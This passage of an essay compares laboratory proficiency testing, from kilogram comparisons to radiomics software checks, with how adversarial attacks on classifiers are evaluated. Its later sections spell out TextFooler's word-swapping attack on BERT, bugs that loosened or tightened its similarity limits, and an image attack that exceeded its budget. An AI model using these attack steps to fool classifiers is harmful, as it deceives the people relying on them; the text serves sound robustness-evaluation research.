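The provider also needs an uncertainty for the consensus value. Following the manual, it multiplies the robust spread by 1.25 and divides by the square root of the number of results. That gives a standard uncertainty of about 0.7 here, or ±1.4 when doubled. The formula depends only on how much the laboratories disagree and how many there are.

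### Checking the item

A score is unfair if participants receive items that differ, so the provider has to check that the items are homogeneous (alike) and stable (unchanging during the round). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources works through a homogeneity check for endosulfan sulfate, a pesticide residue. The provider picks ten containers using random numbers, takes two portions from each, and measures all twenty portions in random order.

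Two portions from one container should be identical, so the difference between them is mostly measurement error. If results vary more between containers than that error can explain, the containers must differ. In the example, the average was 1.03 mg/kg and σ was 0.155. The standard deviation was 0.025 for measurement error and 0.032 for differences between containers.

The differences between containers were statistically significant, but the provider accepted the batch because they were only about a fifth of σ. The formal limit is based on 0.3σ, with some allowance for chance. The two portions from one container differed by 0.087 mg/kg, just within the limit of the test for outlying pairs.

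To check stability, the provider measures items again at the end of the round, or after storing them under the conditions expected in transit. Usually, the average must not have moved by more than 0.3σ. Stability matters even more when one object travels from laboratory to laboratory, because if it changes along the way, later participants measure a different item.

### A comparison of kilograms

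National metrology institutes maintain their countries' measurement standards. Under a mutual recognition arrangement drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), they accept each other's standards and calibration certificates. This acceptance is based partly on evidence from key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same objects. As with method trials, ISO/IEC does not usually call these comparisons proficiency tests, but the procedure is very similar.

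*Key comparison of 1 kg stainless steel mass standards* (Becerra, Borys and colleagues, 2014) describes a comparison that began in 2011, organised by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris. Sixteen institutes took part in four groups of four, and each group passed round two steel cylinders of about 1 kg, called travelling standards. BIPM weighed the cylinders before they left and after they came back. Two of the 34 shipments had problems at customs.

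All eight weights gained between 0.002 and 0.014 mg over the comparison. BIPM estimated a steady rate of gain for each weight and corrected every institute's result according to its date.

Nobody had an independent value for the cylinders, so the reference value had to come from the participants' results. They voted on how to calculate it, and nine of the 17 voters (the institutes and BIPM) chose a form of least squares that gives more weight to institutes with smaller uncertainties. The method also accounts for errors that institutes share, for example because BIPM calibrated their reference weights.

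The organisers first checked whether the results were consistent with one another. For each cylinder, they divided every institute's deviation from the weighted mean by its uncertainty, squared the answers and added them up. With five results, the sum should stay below 9.49. It did in three of the groups, but in the fourth it was 62.1 for one cylinder and 91.9 for the other.

The cause was the National Physical Laboratory of India. After correction for drift, it had found one cylinder to be 0.718 mg heavier than 1 kg, whereas the others in its group had found between 0.808 and 0.837 mg. The organisers contacted the laboratory several times and asked it to check for numerical errors, without saying how large the discrepancy was or in which direction. Withholding this information keeps a laboratory from searching for a correction that would make its results agree with the others. The Indian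 laboratory found no error and left its results unchanged.

The organisers then left the Indian results out of the reference value, and the two sums fell to 3.0 and 2.8, well below the limit of 7.81 for four results. They still published the laboratory's deviation, −0.1125 mg (about one part in nine million), with an expanded uncertainty of 0.0246 mg. The ratio of the two is 4.58, above the limit of 1. This ratio is essentially an E_n score, except that the uncertainty also allows for errors that the institutes share.

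The difference between the two cylinders was also a clue to the cause. An error in a laboratory's reference kilogram should shift the measured values of both cylinders equally and leave the difference between them almost unchanged. But the Indian figure for the difference was also wrong, by roughly 0.03 mg. Becerra and colleagues attribute this to the laboratory's measurement capability, since the other institutes' figures showed that the cylinders had stayed stable relative to each other.

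South Africa's institute revised its values after the organisers contacted it, and then came close to failing, with a deviation of 0.0380 mg and an expanded uncertainty of 0.0383 mg, a ratio of 0.99.

Becerra and colleagues acknowledge that excluding an outlier in this way is a purely statistical decision. The calculation would have excluded India even if India had been right and the other institutes wrong. Many of the institutes also shared a small error. Those that had last sent their reference kilogram to BIPM more than five years earlier were on average 0.0157 mg below BIPM's value, compared with 0.0029 mg for those with a more recent calibration. Becerra and colleagues recommended more frequent calibrations and more study of how the reference weights age.

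Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant instead of a metal cylinder, so institutes can produce their own kilograms independently. These kilograms do not yet agree well enough for institutes to rely on them separately. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026), which covers a comparison of ten institutes, reports that institutes still use a consensus value for the mass standards they pass on to others. A committee updates this value after each comparison.

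One of China's two travelling standards in that comparison was 0.163 mg above BIPM's value. The organisers discarded it, although China's other standard was only 0.032 mg below that value.

Germany's institute, PTB, found a fault in its own data analysis by investigating its X-ray system. PTB derives the kilogram from a silicon sphere and has to add the mass of the thin layer on its surface, which it measures with X-rays. Its fitting procedure sometimes overestimated the background in the X-ray data and so underestimated the oxygen in the layer. Correcting this added about 0.014 mg, and PTB's results in the comparisons of 2019 and 2021 contained a similar error. A comparison could not easily have revealed the fault, because 0.014 mg is about one standard uncertainty for PTB's kilogram. Similarly, a small fault in attack code could pass round after round if it shifted robust accuracy by no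 more than the scheme's tolerance.

### When most laboratories share an error

A robust average protects a consensus value against a few bad results, but not against an error that most laboratories make in the same direction. The provider needs a value from outside the group to detect such an error.

De Bièvre, Savory and colleagues (1988), in *Meeting the need for reference measurements*, obtained outside values for lithium, a psychiatric drug whose blood level doctors have to monitor. They prepared four pools of serum and a solution in water, and sent them to five laboratories chosen for their competence, without disclosing the lithium concentrations. The researchers measured the same samples by isotope dilution mass spectrometry. They added a known amount of one lithium isotope to each sample, measured its ratio to another isotope, and calculated the original amount of lithium from that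 ratio. The averages below come from the individual readings they published.

| Sample | Reference value (mmol/L) | Range of readings | Average reading | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serum, no lithium added | 0.0193 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.6 times too high |
| Serum, low | 0.621 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.643 | +4% |
| Serum, medium | 1.205 | 1.16 to 1.31 | 1.239 | +3% |
| Serum, high | 2.195 | 2.16 to 2.41 | 2.251 | +3% |
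| Water | 1.514 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.344 | −11% |

In the serum with no added lithium, every reading was too high. Algorithm A does not correct this, because no reading stands out enough for it to adjust by more than a trivial amount. It gives a consensus of 0.07 with an expanded uncertainty of about 0.02, a range of 0.05 to 0.09, which excludes the reference value of 0.0193. If a provider also took σ from the spread of these readings, the laboratory closest to the reference value, which reported 0.03 twice, would get a z-score of about −1.4, the worst in the round. The laboratories that reported 0.10 would get about +1.1.

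Baer and colleagues describe the same pattern in the first official IMEP round, which tested lithium in human serum in 1989. The apparent outlier agreed best with the reference value, and the other laboratories seemed to share a systematic error. Scoring against a consensus value would have led the best laboratory towards the others' error.

The usual defence of consensus values is that different laboratories have different biases, which largely cancel in the average if they point in different directions. The lithium data partly support this. In the three pools with added lithium, the average was within 4% of the reference value, closer than many of the individual readings. But even for lithium in water, the simplest sample, the average was 11% too low.

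Laboratories also have trouble judging their own accuracy. In the fourth IMEP round, about 12 laboratories measured lithium, copper and zinc in cattle serum. *The IRMM International Measurement Evaluation Programme (IMEP) IMEP-4* (Lamberty, Savory and Moody, 1998) reports that the results were spread over more than ±50%, unevenly around the reference value, although the laboratories had claimed an accuracy of 5% to 10%. Laboratories that rated themselves more experienced did not do noticeably better.

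The 23rd round is especially useful because the organisers could work out how a shared error might arise. Baer and colleagues describe how 59 participants measured pollutants called polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons in water containing humic acid, a natural substance to which the pollutants stick. To correct for the pollutant their procedure misses, chemists add a known amount of a labelled version and measure how much they recover. The labelled version also needs time to stick to the humic acid. A laboratory that adds it just before the analysis recovers a larger share of the labelled version than of the original pollutant, so it makes too small a correction and reports too little pollution.

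The participants' results were skewed towards low values, most strongly for the larger molecules, even though the organisers had supplied instructions for preparing the samples. Baer and colleagues think participants probably underestimated the effect of the humic acid.

One of the two expert laboratories that supplied reference values had made this mistake too. It had added the labelled version immediately before the analysis, while the other had waited 24 hours, and their values for the larger molecules disagreed. The organisers gave priority to the laboratory that had waited, which they could justify because they had a chemical explanation for the difference.

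If research teams all ran the same weak attack, the calculated uncertainty of their consensus value would still shrink with each team that joined.

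## Medical image software: circulating a data file in place of a sample

In radiomics, software reduces a medical scan to a few hundred measurements, called features. Some are simple, such as a tumour's volume or average brightness. Others describe texture, such as how often a bright spot lies next to a dark one. Researchers hope to use features to predict how a disease will progress or respond to treatment, but two programs often give different values for the same feature of the same image.

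The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI), an international group of researchers, set out in 2016 to fix this by giving every team the same file. In the first part of the work, 25 teams computed up to 174 features (Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues, 2020, *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative*). Only teams that had written their own software could join.

### From 80 voxels to a lung scan

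The first test item was an artificial three-dimensional image of 80 voxels (3D pixels), 74 of which formed the region to measure. It was small enough for the organisers to calculate the exact value of every feature by hand, except the 29 that describe shape.

The second file was a CT scan of a patient with lung cancer, with the tumour already outlined. Software usually processes a scan before computing features, for example by resampling it onto an even grid and sorting the brightness values into bins. The organisers specified five combinations of such steps. Texture features also have several variants, so the 174 features produced 487 values for the small object and 1,347 for the scan.

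For each value, the organisers cut the submissions to three significant digits and took the most common one as a tentative reference value. They called agreement weak if fewer than three teams matched it, moderate for three to five teams, strong for six to nine and very strong for ten or more. They kept a reference value only if at least three teams matched it and those teams made up more than half of those that had submitted a value.

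For the small object, shape features could differ from the reference by up to 0.5%, and the other features had no tolerance. For the scan, the organisers rotated and shifted the image slightly, and grew or shrank the tumour outline, in 336 combinations. They set the tolerance at 5% of the interquartile range of the resulting feature values. Like a σ fixed in advance, this limit did not depend on how well the teams performed.

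The first results for the small object came in by September 2016. The organisers showed all the teams the latest results roughly every month. The study leader also told teams where their values differed from the exact answers or from other teams' values. The teams then corrected their code and submitted again, until the organisers stopped the process in March 2019.

| | Small object, start | Small object, end | Lung scan, start | Lung scan, end |
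|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values compared | 302 | 487 | 1,075 | 1,347 |
| Fewer than three teams matched | 76.8% | 0.4% | 65.4% | 1.4% |
| No more than half of submitting teams matched | 48.7% | 0.4% | 56.7% | 1.5% |
| Six or more teams matched | 7.3% | 95.1% | 2.8% | 90.6% |

The 76.8% exaggerates the early disagreement, because agreement also counted as weak when few teams had programmed a feature. In 99 of those 232 cases, most of the teams that submitted a value matched, and sometimes only one team had submitted one. The third row is a better measure, and there the teams still failed to agree on about half of the values. Part of the rise in the last row came from new teams joining.

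### What caused the disagreements

Some teams had made plain errors, such as reporting lengths in centimetres instead of millimetres or resampling the scan with too little numerical precision. Another error involved the table behind many texture features, which has a row and a column for each brightness level and counts how often each pair of levels occurs side by side. Some programs dropped the rows for levels that were missing from the image. The small object exposed this bug because it contained levels 1, 3, 4 and 6 but no 2 or 5, so level 6 became row 4, and every feature that used the row number as the brightness came out wrong.

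Other disagreements came from vague definitions. Only one of 11 teams initially matched the reference value for surface area, because teams measured the surface in different ways. After the organisers specified a mesh wrapped around the region, 11 of 12 teams matched it. Names also caused confusion. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, and a program may report either under the same name.

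A few differences remained at the end. Of the 22 teams that computed the variance of the small object's brightness, 8 did not match the reference value. One possible cause is that some programs divide the sum of squares by 74, the number of voxels, and others by 73, as is usual when estimating a variance from a sample. The results differ by 1.4%, enough to show in three significant digits.

Five of the 174 features never got a reliable reference value. Four of them require the program to find the smallest box or ellipsoid that encloses the tumour, a complex search that few teams had programmed. These four are the most like attack code, because a program that stops searching too early gives an ellipsoid that is too large, just as a weak attack gives a robust accuracy that is too high.

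### New patients, later phases and compliance

To validate the results, nine teams computed the features from CT, PET and MRI scans of 51 patients with soft-tissue sarcoma, a different cancer. The organisers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation comes from differences between patients rather than between teams. The lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above 0.90 for 166 of the 174 features on CT, and for 164 on each of PET and MRI.

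However, the organisers had first removed any feature whose reference values a team's software could not reproduce on the lung scan. The validation therefore shows that programs that passed the earlier test also agree on new images, but not how many programs would pass.

A second project standardised filters, which bring out edges or other patterns in a scan before the software computes features. Whybra, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2024) describe the work of 15 teams in *The image biomarker standardization initiative*. The number of filtered test images on which at least three teams and a majority agreed rose from 17 to 33 out of 36. Images matched only if every voxel agreed to within 1% of the image's brightness range. On the sarcoma scans, agreement was good or excellent for 458 of 486 features (94%). This time the teams could not see each other's validation results, although the organisers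 told them about obvious configuration errors.

Most of the features that agreed poorly involved dividing by a number close to zero, which turned negligible differences between programs into large ones.

The initiative is now working on the standardised uptake value, a measure of how much radioactive tracer a tissue absorbs in a PET scan. Scanner manufacturers differ in how they store the information needed to calculate it, so IBSI is preparing test files that cover both common and rare cases. The teams held their first online meeting in March 2026, according to IBSI's *News about the Initiative*.

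Some developers now claim that their published software complies with the first two standards. *Process image and compute quantitative image features*, the documentation for the free radiomics package MIRP, states that the package's processing is compliant. The *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026) makes a similar claim for another package, based on the team's participation in every phase. But these are the developers' own statements, and Whybra and colleagues warn that taking part does not guarantee compliance, since later changes to the software can undo it. A review, *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)*, still lists software among the reasons why feature values vary for the same data. Anyone who relies on a package should run the test files through the installed version.

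### Answers certified in advance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US metrology institute, had already used data files to test statistics software in the 1990s, but it worked out the answers itself. NIST's *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* describes 58 datasets with certified results for averages and standard deviations, analysis of variance, and linear and nonlinear regression.

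For the linear methods, NIST programmed simple algorithms and carried 500 digits through every step, so rounding could not affect the answer. Nonlinear regression has no exact formula and requires a search for the best fit, so NIST certified the best available solution after at least two algorithms and two software packages had confirmed it. The nonlinear values therefore rest partly on agreement between programs.

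The usual score is the log relative error (LRE), which is roughly the number of correct significant digits. If c is the program's result and t the certified value,

$$\mathrm{LRE} = -\log_{10}\frac{|c-t|}{|t|}$$

One dataset contains 1,001 numbers close to 10,000,000.2 that differ only in the last decimal place. Their standard deviation is exactly 0.1. If a program reports 0.1000000005, the relative error is 0.0000000005/0.1, or 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the LRE is 8.3. The statistics package Stata scored 8.3, according to a log its maker published.

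A badly chosen formula gives far worse results. NIST's *Univariate Summary Statistics* warns against subtracting one large sum from another, a shortcut from the days of desk calculators. On this dataset both sums are about 10¹⁷ and the difference should be 10. In standard double-precision arithmetic, neighbouring representable numbers of that size are 16 apart, so the program cannot get 10. The shortcut is algebraically correct and would cause no trouble on most everyday data.

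Stata tested version 18 of its software on all 58 datasets in 2023. In ten of the eleven linear regressions, the coefficients had between 6.4 and 15 correct digits. In the eleventh, the variables were so closely related that the program dropped two of them. Stata reports that most other packages do the same and that most reviewers accept this. For nonlinear regression, the coefficients had between 4.7 and 10.6 correct digits, but in 5 of the 27 cases the program found no solution from the first set of starting values and needed the second. Stata was testing its own product, though anyone with the package can repeat the tests.

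Three of the analysis-of-variance datasets gave scores of only 4.2 to 4.4, which Stata attributes to the test itself. The data include values such as 1,000,000,000,000.4, which a computer using double precision stores as roughly 1,000,000,000,000.40002, so the program analyses slightly different data from those NIST certified. When Stata multiplied the values by ten, so that the computer could store them exactly, the score rose to 15. According to Stata, no package that stores numbers this way has ever scored above 4.6 on the original files. Comparing packages with each other would not have revealed the problem, because they all read the file in the same way.

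### What a file makes easier and harder

Every participant gets an exact copy of the file, so the provider doesn't have to check whether ten containers hold the same material or whether a steel weight has gained mass in transit. However, the Stata case shows that the copies may change when software loads them.

Unlike a blood sample, a data file also doesn't spoil or run out. IBSI publishes its reference values and the participants' full results, so a developer who wasn't involved can take the same test years later.

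The cause of an error is also much easier to find with a data file than with a physical sample. A laboratory that gets a bad glucose result may have to investigate the reagent, the instrument and the technician, and it may have used up the sample. A programmer can rerun the same file and compare each intermediate step with a calculation by hand. The designers can also build the file to expose particular faults. One of the filter project's test objects was blank except for a single bright voxel. Filtering it produces a picture of the filter, so a wrong size or orientation is easy to spot.

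Once a test file and its answers are public, developers can tune a program to match them. They may do this without meaning to cheat, by changing the code until the output is right and stopping there, with a fault that would still show on other data. Clinical proficiency testing providers avoid this by sending new samples in each round. Even without tuning, a fixed set of files tests only some of the ways code can fail. NIST's *STRD Background Information* (2018) cautions that software may pass every dataset and still give wrong results on a user's own data. Passing does give some assurance, because other software has failed on these datasets.

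### Correct, or only in agreement?

IBSI's procedure would count as collusion under the rules of medical proficiency testing, because the teams saw each other's answers every month. IBSI aimed to standardise the calculations, not to grade the teams, but the teams could still have converged on each other's answers without those answers being right.

There is good evidence that the answers for the small object are right. The organisers had exact values for everything except shape, so they would have noticed an error even if most teams had made it.

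The scan had no exact values to check against, so the reference was whatever the largest group of teams reported. Teams outside that group were told that their values differed and looked for a fault, while teams inside it had less reason to look. The organisers also revised three of the five processing combinations during the exercise, so the reference changed as well as the teams' results.

Zwanenburg and colleagues checked whether shared code could explain the agreement. Teams from at least three institutions, using more than one programming language, agreed on every accepted value, which makes a common bug unlikely. However, all the teams worked from the same document. If it contained a mistake, they could all have programmed that mistake, and the sarcoma scans would not have revealed it because the programs would have repeated it.

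For most features this matters little, because whether to divide by 74 or 73 is a convention, and once everyone has adopted the same one, no further fact can prove them wrong. NIST's approach avoids the question, but only where someone can calculate the answer independently. The trade magazine Spectroscopy (2025) notes that NIST has certified results for only a few of the simplest statistical methods.

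Robust accuracy is not a convention, because whether an adversarial input exists within the budget does not depend on what research groups agree on. If an organiser circulated a model and asked every group with an unusual result to look for a bug, the group with the strongest attack would be among them.

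## TextFooler: an attack whose code did not enforce its stated limits

Researchers can check whether an attack on an image kept to its perturbation budget by subtracting the original image from the altered one. Text has no equally simple measure, because whether a swapped word is a small change depends on what the two words mean. Researchers who attack text classifiers therefore define the budget as limits on similarity, which software has to calculate, so a mistake in the calculation changes the budget.

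*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, one of the best-known attacks of this kind. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms until a classifier's label changes, for example from "positive review" to "negative review". It uses only the classifier's labels and confidence scores, not its gradients.

### How the attack works

TextFooler relies on embeddings, which represent a word or sentence as a long list of numbers. Each list defines a direction, and similar meanings should have similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack runs as follows:

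1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the classifier's answer changes. Rank the words by this effect, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
2. Take the top-ranked word and find up to 50 synonyms whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.
3. Discard synonyms that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining synonym into the text, and discard it if the similarity between the texts before and after falls below a second minimum. A program called the Universal Sentence Encoder supplies the embeddings for this check.
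5. If any synonym changes the classifier's answer, keep the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% on single-sentence film reviews by changing about one word in six. Researchers still use the attack. *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) includes a film review altered by TextFooler among its examples.

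### Two faults in opposite directions

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe TextAttack, a public library that reimplements 16 attacks on text. They warn that reimplementing attacks is error-prone because source code is often missing and papers leave out small details. Di Jin, TextFooler's first author, is also an author of this paper.

Comments in the TextAttack source code record two discrepancies between the TextFooler paper and its released code. The first is in the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement, which was 0.7 in the paper but 0.5 in the code. The code therefore accepted synonyms up to 60° from the original word, exceeding the paper's limit of about 46°.

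The second discrepancy is in the sentence check. If c is the cosine similarity of two sentences, the usual formula for angular similarity, and the one in TextFooler's code, are

$$s_{\text{correct}} = 1-\frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}\qquad s_{\text{code}} = 1-\arccos(c)$$

The arccosine gives the angle in radians, and dividing by π puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the division, a minimum score of 0.5 limits the angle to 0.5 radians, or 28.6°. On the correct scale, that angle scores 1 − 0.5/π, or 0.841, so the code enforced a minimum of 0.841 instead of the intended 0.5.

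| How the sentence limit of 0.5 is read | Largest angle allowed | Cosine of that angle |
|---|---|---|
| Angular similarity, correct formula | 90° | 0 |
| Cosine similarity, the measure named in the paper | 60° | 0.5 |
| The released code | 28.6° | 0.878 |

The missing π made the sentence limit stricter under either reading, which hindered the attack, whereas the loose word limit helped it. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence check entirely, BERT's accuracy on the film reviews under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. A correctly scaled check would presumably have given a figure between the two, so the missing π probably raised accuracy by about five points at most. They did not measure how many successes the looser word limit added.

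### A moving reference and unchecked short texts

The sentence check also compared the wrong pair of texts. The paper's definition of a valid adversarial text requires it to be similar to the original, but its algorithm compares each new version with the version just before the latest swap. TextAttack reproduces the algorithm's rule, which lets small changes add up. A successful attack on the film reviews changed about three words on average. Three swaps of 28.6° each could move a sentence almost 86° from the original, past the 60° that a cosine limit of 0.5 would allow.

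TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the sentence check for texts of fewer than 15 words. This exempts many of the sentences that TextFooler alters in SNLI and MultiNLI, which average about 8 and 11 words respectively. In both datasets, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

Other attacks inherited these choices, including BAE, a 2020 attack built on TextFooler's code. In an email quoted in the TextAttack source, one of BAE's authors explained that, to keep the comparison with TextFooler fair, BAE used the same moving reference and lowered the minimum similarity for short texts to 0.1, which accepted nearly everything. For longer texts, BAE's paper gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8, which allows an angle of up to 37°, but because of the missing π, its code allowed only 11.5°.

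TextAttack, a library meant to make attacks comparable, appears to contain a new mistake in its version of BAE. It correctly converts the limit to 0.936 on the angular scale, but then applies that number to the plain cosine, which allows an angle of about 21°. The paper, the original code and TextAttack therefore each use a different value for the same nominal limit.

### What human readers accepted

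Jin and colleagues asked people whether altered sentences were similar to the originals, and got average scores of 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1 on two datasets. Morris, Lifland and colleagues thought this was the wrong question, because people may call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), they instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). For each combination of attack and dataset, ten paid online workers judged each of 100 successful examples.

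Workers rated whether each attack's changes preserved the meaning of the original text, and Morris and colleagues had proposed a minimum score of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym attack, averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. When the workers saw a mixture of real film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler, they told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

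In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack. But a person would probably call the new phrase negative too, so it is doubtful that BERT was wrong.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search procedure. They asked people to judge pairs of words and set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. Keeping that setting, they generated examples at five minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, at which readers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They also added the grammar checker. Their version used a different sentence encoder, so its 0.98 is not on the same scale as TextFooler's 0.5. Success rates here are shares of the texts that BERT classified correctly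 before the attack.

| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, new limits | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

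TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% because of new, stricter limits and a grammar check, not because of repairs to the two faults in its code. Repairing those faults would have raised the minimum word similarity only to 0.7 and loosened the sentence check. Morris and colleagues did not test that combination, so their results don't show how much the faults had inflated the published success rates.

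When the new restrictions were removed one at a time, the attack's success rate rose to between 53% and 87% without the word limit, depending on the dataset, and to between 23% and 45% without the sentence limit. Without the grammar checker, it rose by less than two points.

The new figures do not settle how robust BERT is either. The readers often disagreed, and even at the chosen limit the most popular answer received only about 5.6 of the ten votes on average. A strict minimum also rejects some altered sentences that readers would have accepted, and a better search might have found more successful attacks within the limits.

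### Equal limits reversed a ranking

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler outperformed GeneticAttack. On SNLI, for example, its success rate was 95.8%, against 70.0% for GeneticAttack. But GeneticAttack had a stricter limit on word similarity, equivalent to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same similarity limits on 1,000 single-sentence film reviews. GeneticAttack's search had the higher success rate under both TextFooler's limits (95.0% to 91.1%) and strict limits (12.0% to 10.6%). Morris and colleagues concluded that TextFooler's published advantage came from its lenient limits, not from a better search.

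The second gap is small enough to be chance, but the first is less likely to be. The methods also differed in how many queries they used. Under the strict limits, GeneticAttack's search ran the model about 4,400 times per text, while TextFooler's ran it only 27 times. If an organiser had also fixed the number of queries, the ranking might well have reversed again.

### Broken limits and badly chosen limits

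A limit is broken if the code allows changes that the stated rule forbids, and badly chosen if the rule would fail to serve its purpose even when the code followed it. TextFooler's limit on word similarity was broken, because the code accepted 0.55 when the stated minimum was 0.7. The stated minimum was probably badly chosen too, since readers' judgements suggested a minimum of 0.9, and making the code enforce 0.7 would not have fixed that.

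Some limits are stated too vaguely for a reader to check whether the code enforces them. The developers of TextAttack quote a passage from the paper on another attack, BERT-Attack, that mentions a threshold for sentence similarity but gives no number. They learned only by writing to one of the paper's authors that the minimum had been 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI.

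### Overruns in attacks on images

Few cases of over-budget image attacks have been documented. The clearest involves a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines a model's readings of an image at several resolutions. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reported that their attack cut the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

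Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two designers, tried to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of every change, and got inconsistent results. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traces the problem to the attack's repeated rounds of PGD. Each round started from the previous round's output, and the code measured the budget of 8/255 from that output, not from the original image. In Fort's replication the total change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. With the default 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. This is the same mistake as centring the projection on the current image or using a moving reference, as TextFooler did.

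Zhang agreed with the diagnosis in December 2024, within weeks of the paper's release. In a corrected version, Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 14% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10. The original 48% had come from an attack that was too weak, and the 1% from one that exceeded its perturbation budget. The defence was still far less robust than its designers had claimed. Zhang and colleagues now advise researchers to save the altered images and check them with a separate script.

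Rounding is a less likely cause of overruns. If the original pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, rounding a permitted value to the nearest whole number can't take it past the limit. Rounding could exceed a budget of 7.65, because a change of that size may round to 8. Under a Euclidean budget, rounding can increase the total change, but *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) reports only a slight increase on average. More often, rounding makes an attack fail because saving the image destroys part of a carefully tuned change, as *DMS* (2024) explains. It still matters whether researchers measure the image before or after rounding, and *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that some papers do not mention whether they used rounded images.

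Mistakes of scale can make the allowed change too small or too large. Many models take standardised inputs, meaning that software subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) describes converting the budget to match. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 becomes 32/255 on the standardised scale. A programmer who forgets the conversion allows a real change of only 2/255, and one who applies the converted budget to raw pixels allows 32/255.

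*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a check of the saved files for all 120,000 attacked images. No image had been changed by more than 8/255, and 7,370 were identical to the originals, mostly because rounding had erased the changes.

### What a circulated test item would have caught

A provider could have sent several groups the same text classifier and texts, and asked them to return every altered text they counted as a success. It could then have measured word similarity itself and found the swaps that scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Comparing each final text with the original would have exposed the moving reference, but only if the attack needed several swaps to fool the classifier. The gap in the sentence check would have shown up only if some texts had fewer than 15 words. The same approach would have caught the overrun in Zhang and colleagues'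 attack in the first batch of images.

The missing π is harder to detect because it makes the limit too strict, so every text that passes the faulty limit also passes the correct one. To detect it, the provider would need texts with a known successful swap that the correct limit allows and the faulty code rejects. If the provider collected only success rates, the loose word limit could make up for the successes lost to the missing π.

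Comparing results between groups would not have revealed that 0.7 was a poor choice, because every group that enforced the rule correctly would have accepted the same bad synonyms, and the provider would have marked them as valid. Morris and colleagues found the problem by asking people to read the sentences.

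## DeepSec and Sabre: evaluations whose attacks were too weak

Outsiders usually discover that an attack was too weak by running a better one on the same model. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google, did this for two evaluations that had passed peer review at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. The evaluations came from DeepSec (2019), a platform for comparing many attacks and defences, and Sabre (2024), a single new defence.

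### Faulty copies of known attacks

Ling and colleagues built DeepSec by rewriting published attacks and defences to run in one framework. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) compared four of the rewritten attacks with other versions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM, BIM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

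| Attack | Success in DeepSec | Success elsewhere | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, the one-step attack behind the panda | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's version, on DeepSec's model |
| JSMA, which changes only some of the pixels | 76% | 95% | CleverHans, a shared attack library |
| BIM, a repeated FGSM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier research |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier research |

The first row is the best evidence, because both programs attacked the same model. Carlini also ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The published 30.4% is within one standard deviation of that average, but 66% is almost five above it, so luck does not explain the gap.

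The spread is suspicious because standard FGSM has no random element. With that much variation, two runs of the same code would differ by ten points or more nearly a third of the time. DeepSec reported no error bars, and Carlini notes that many of its comparisons between attacks would not be statistically significant.

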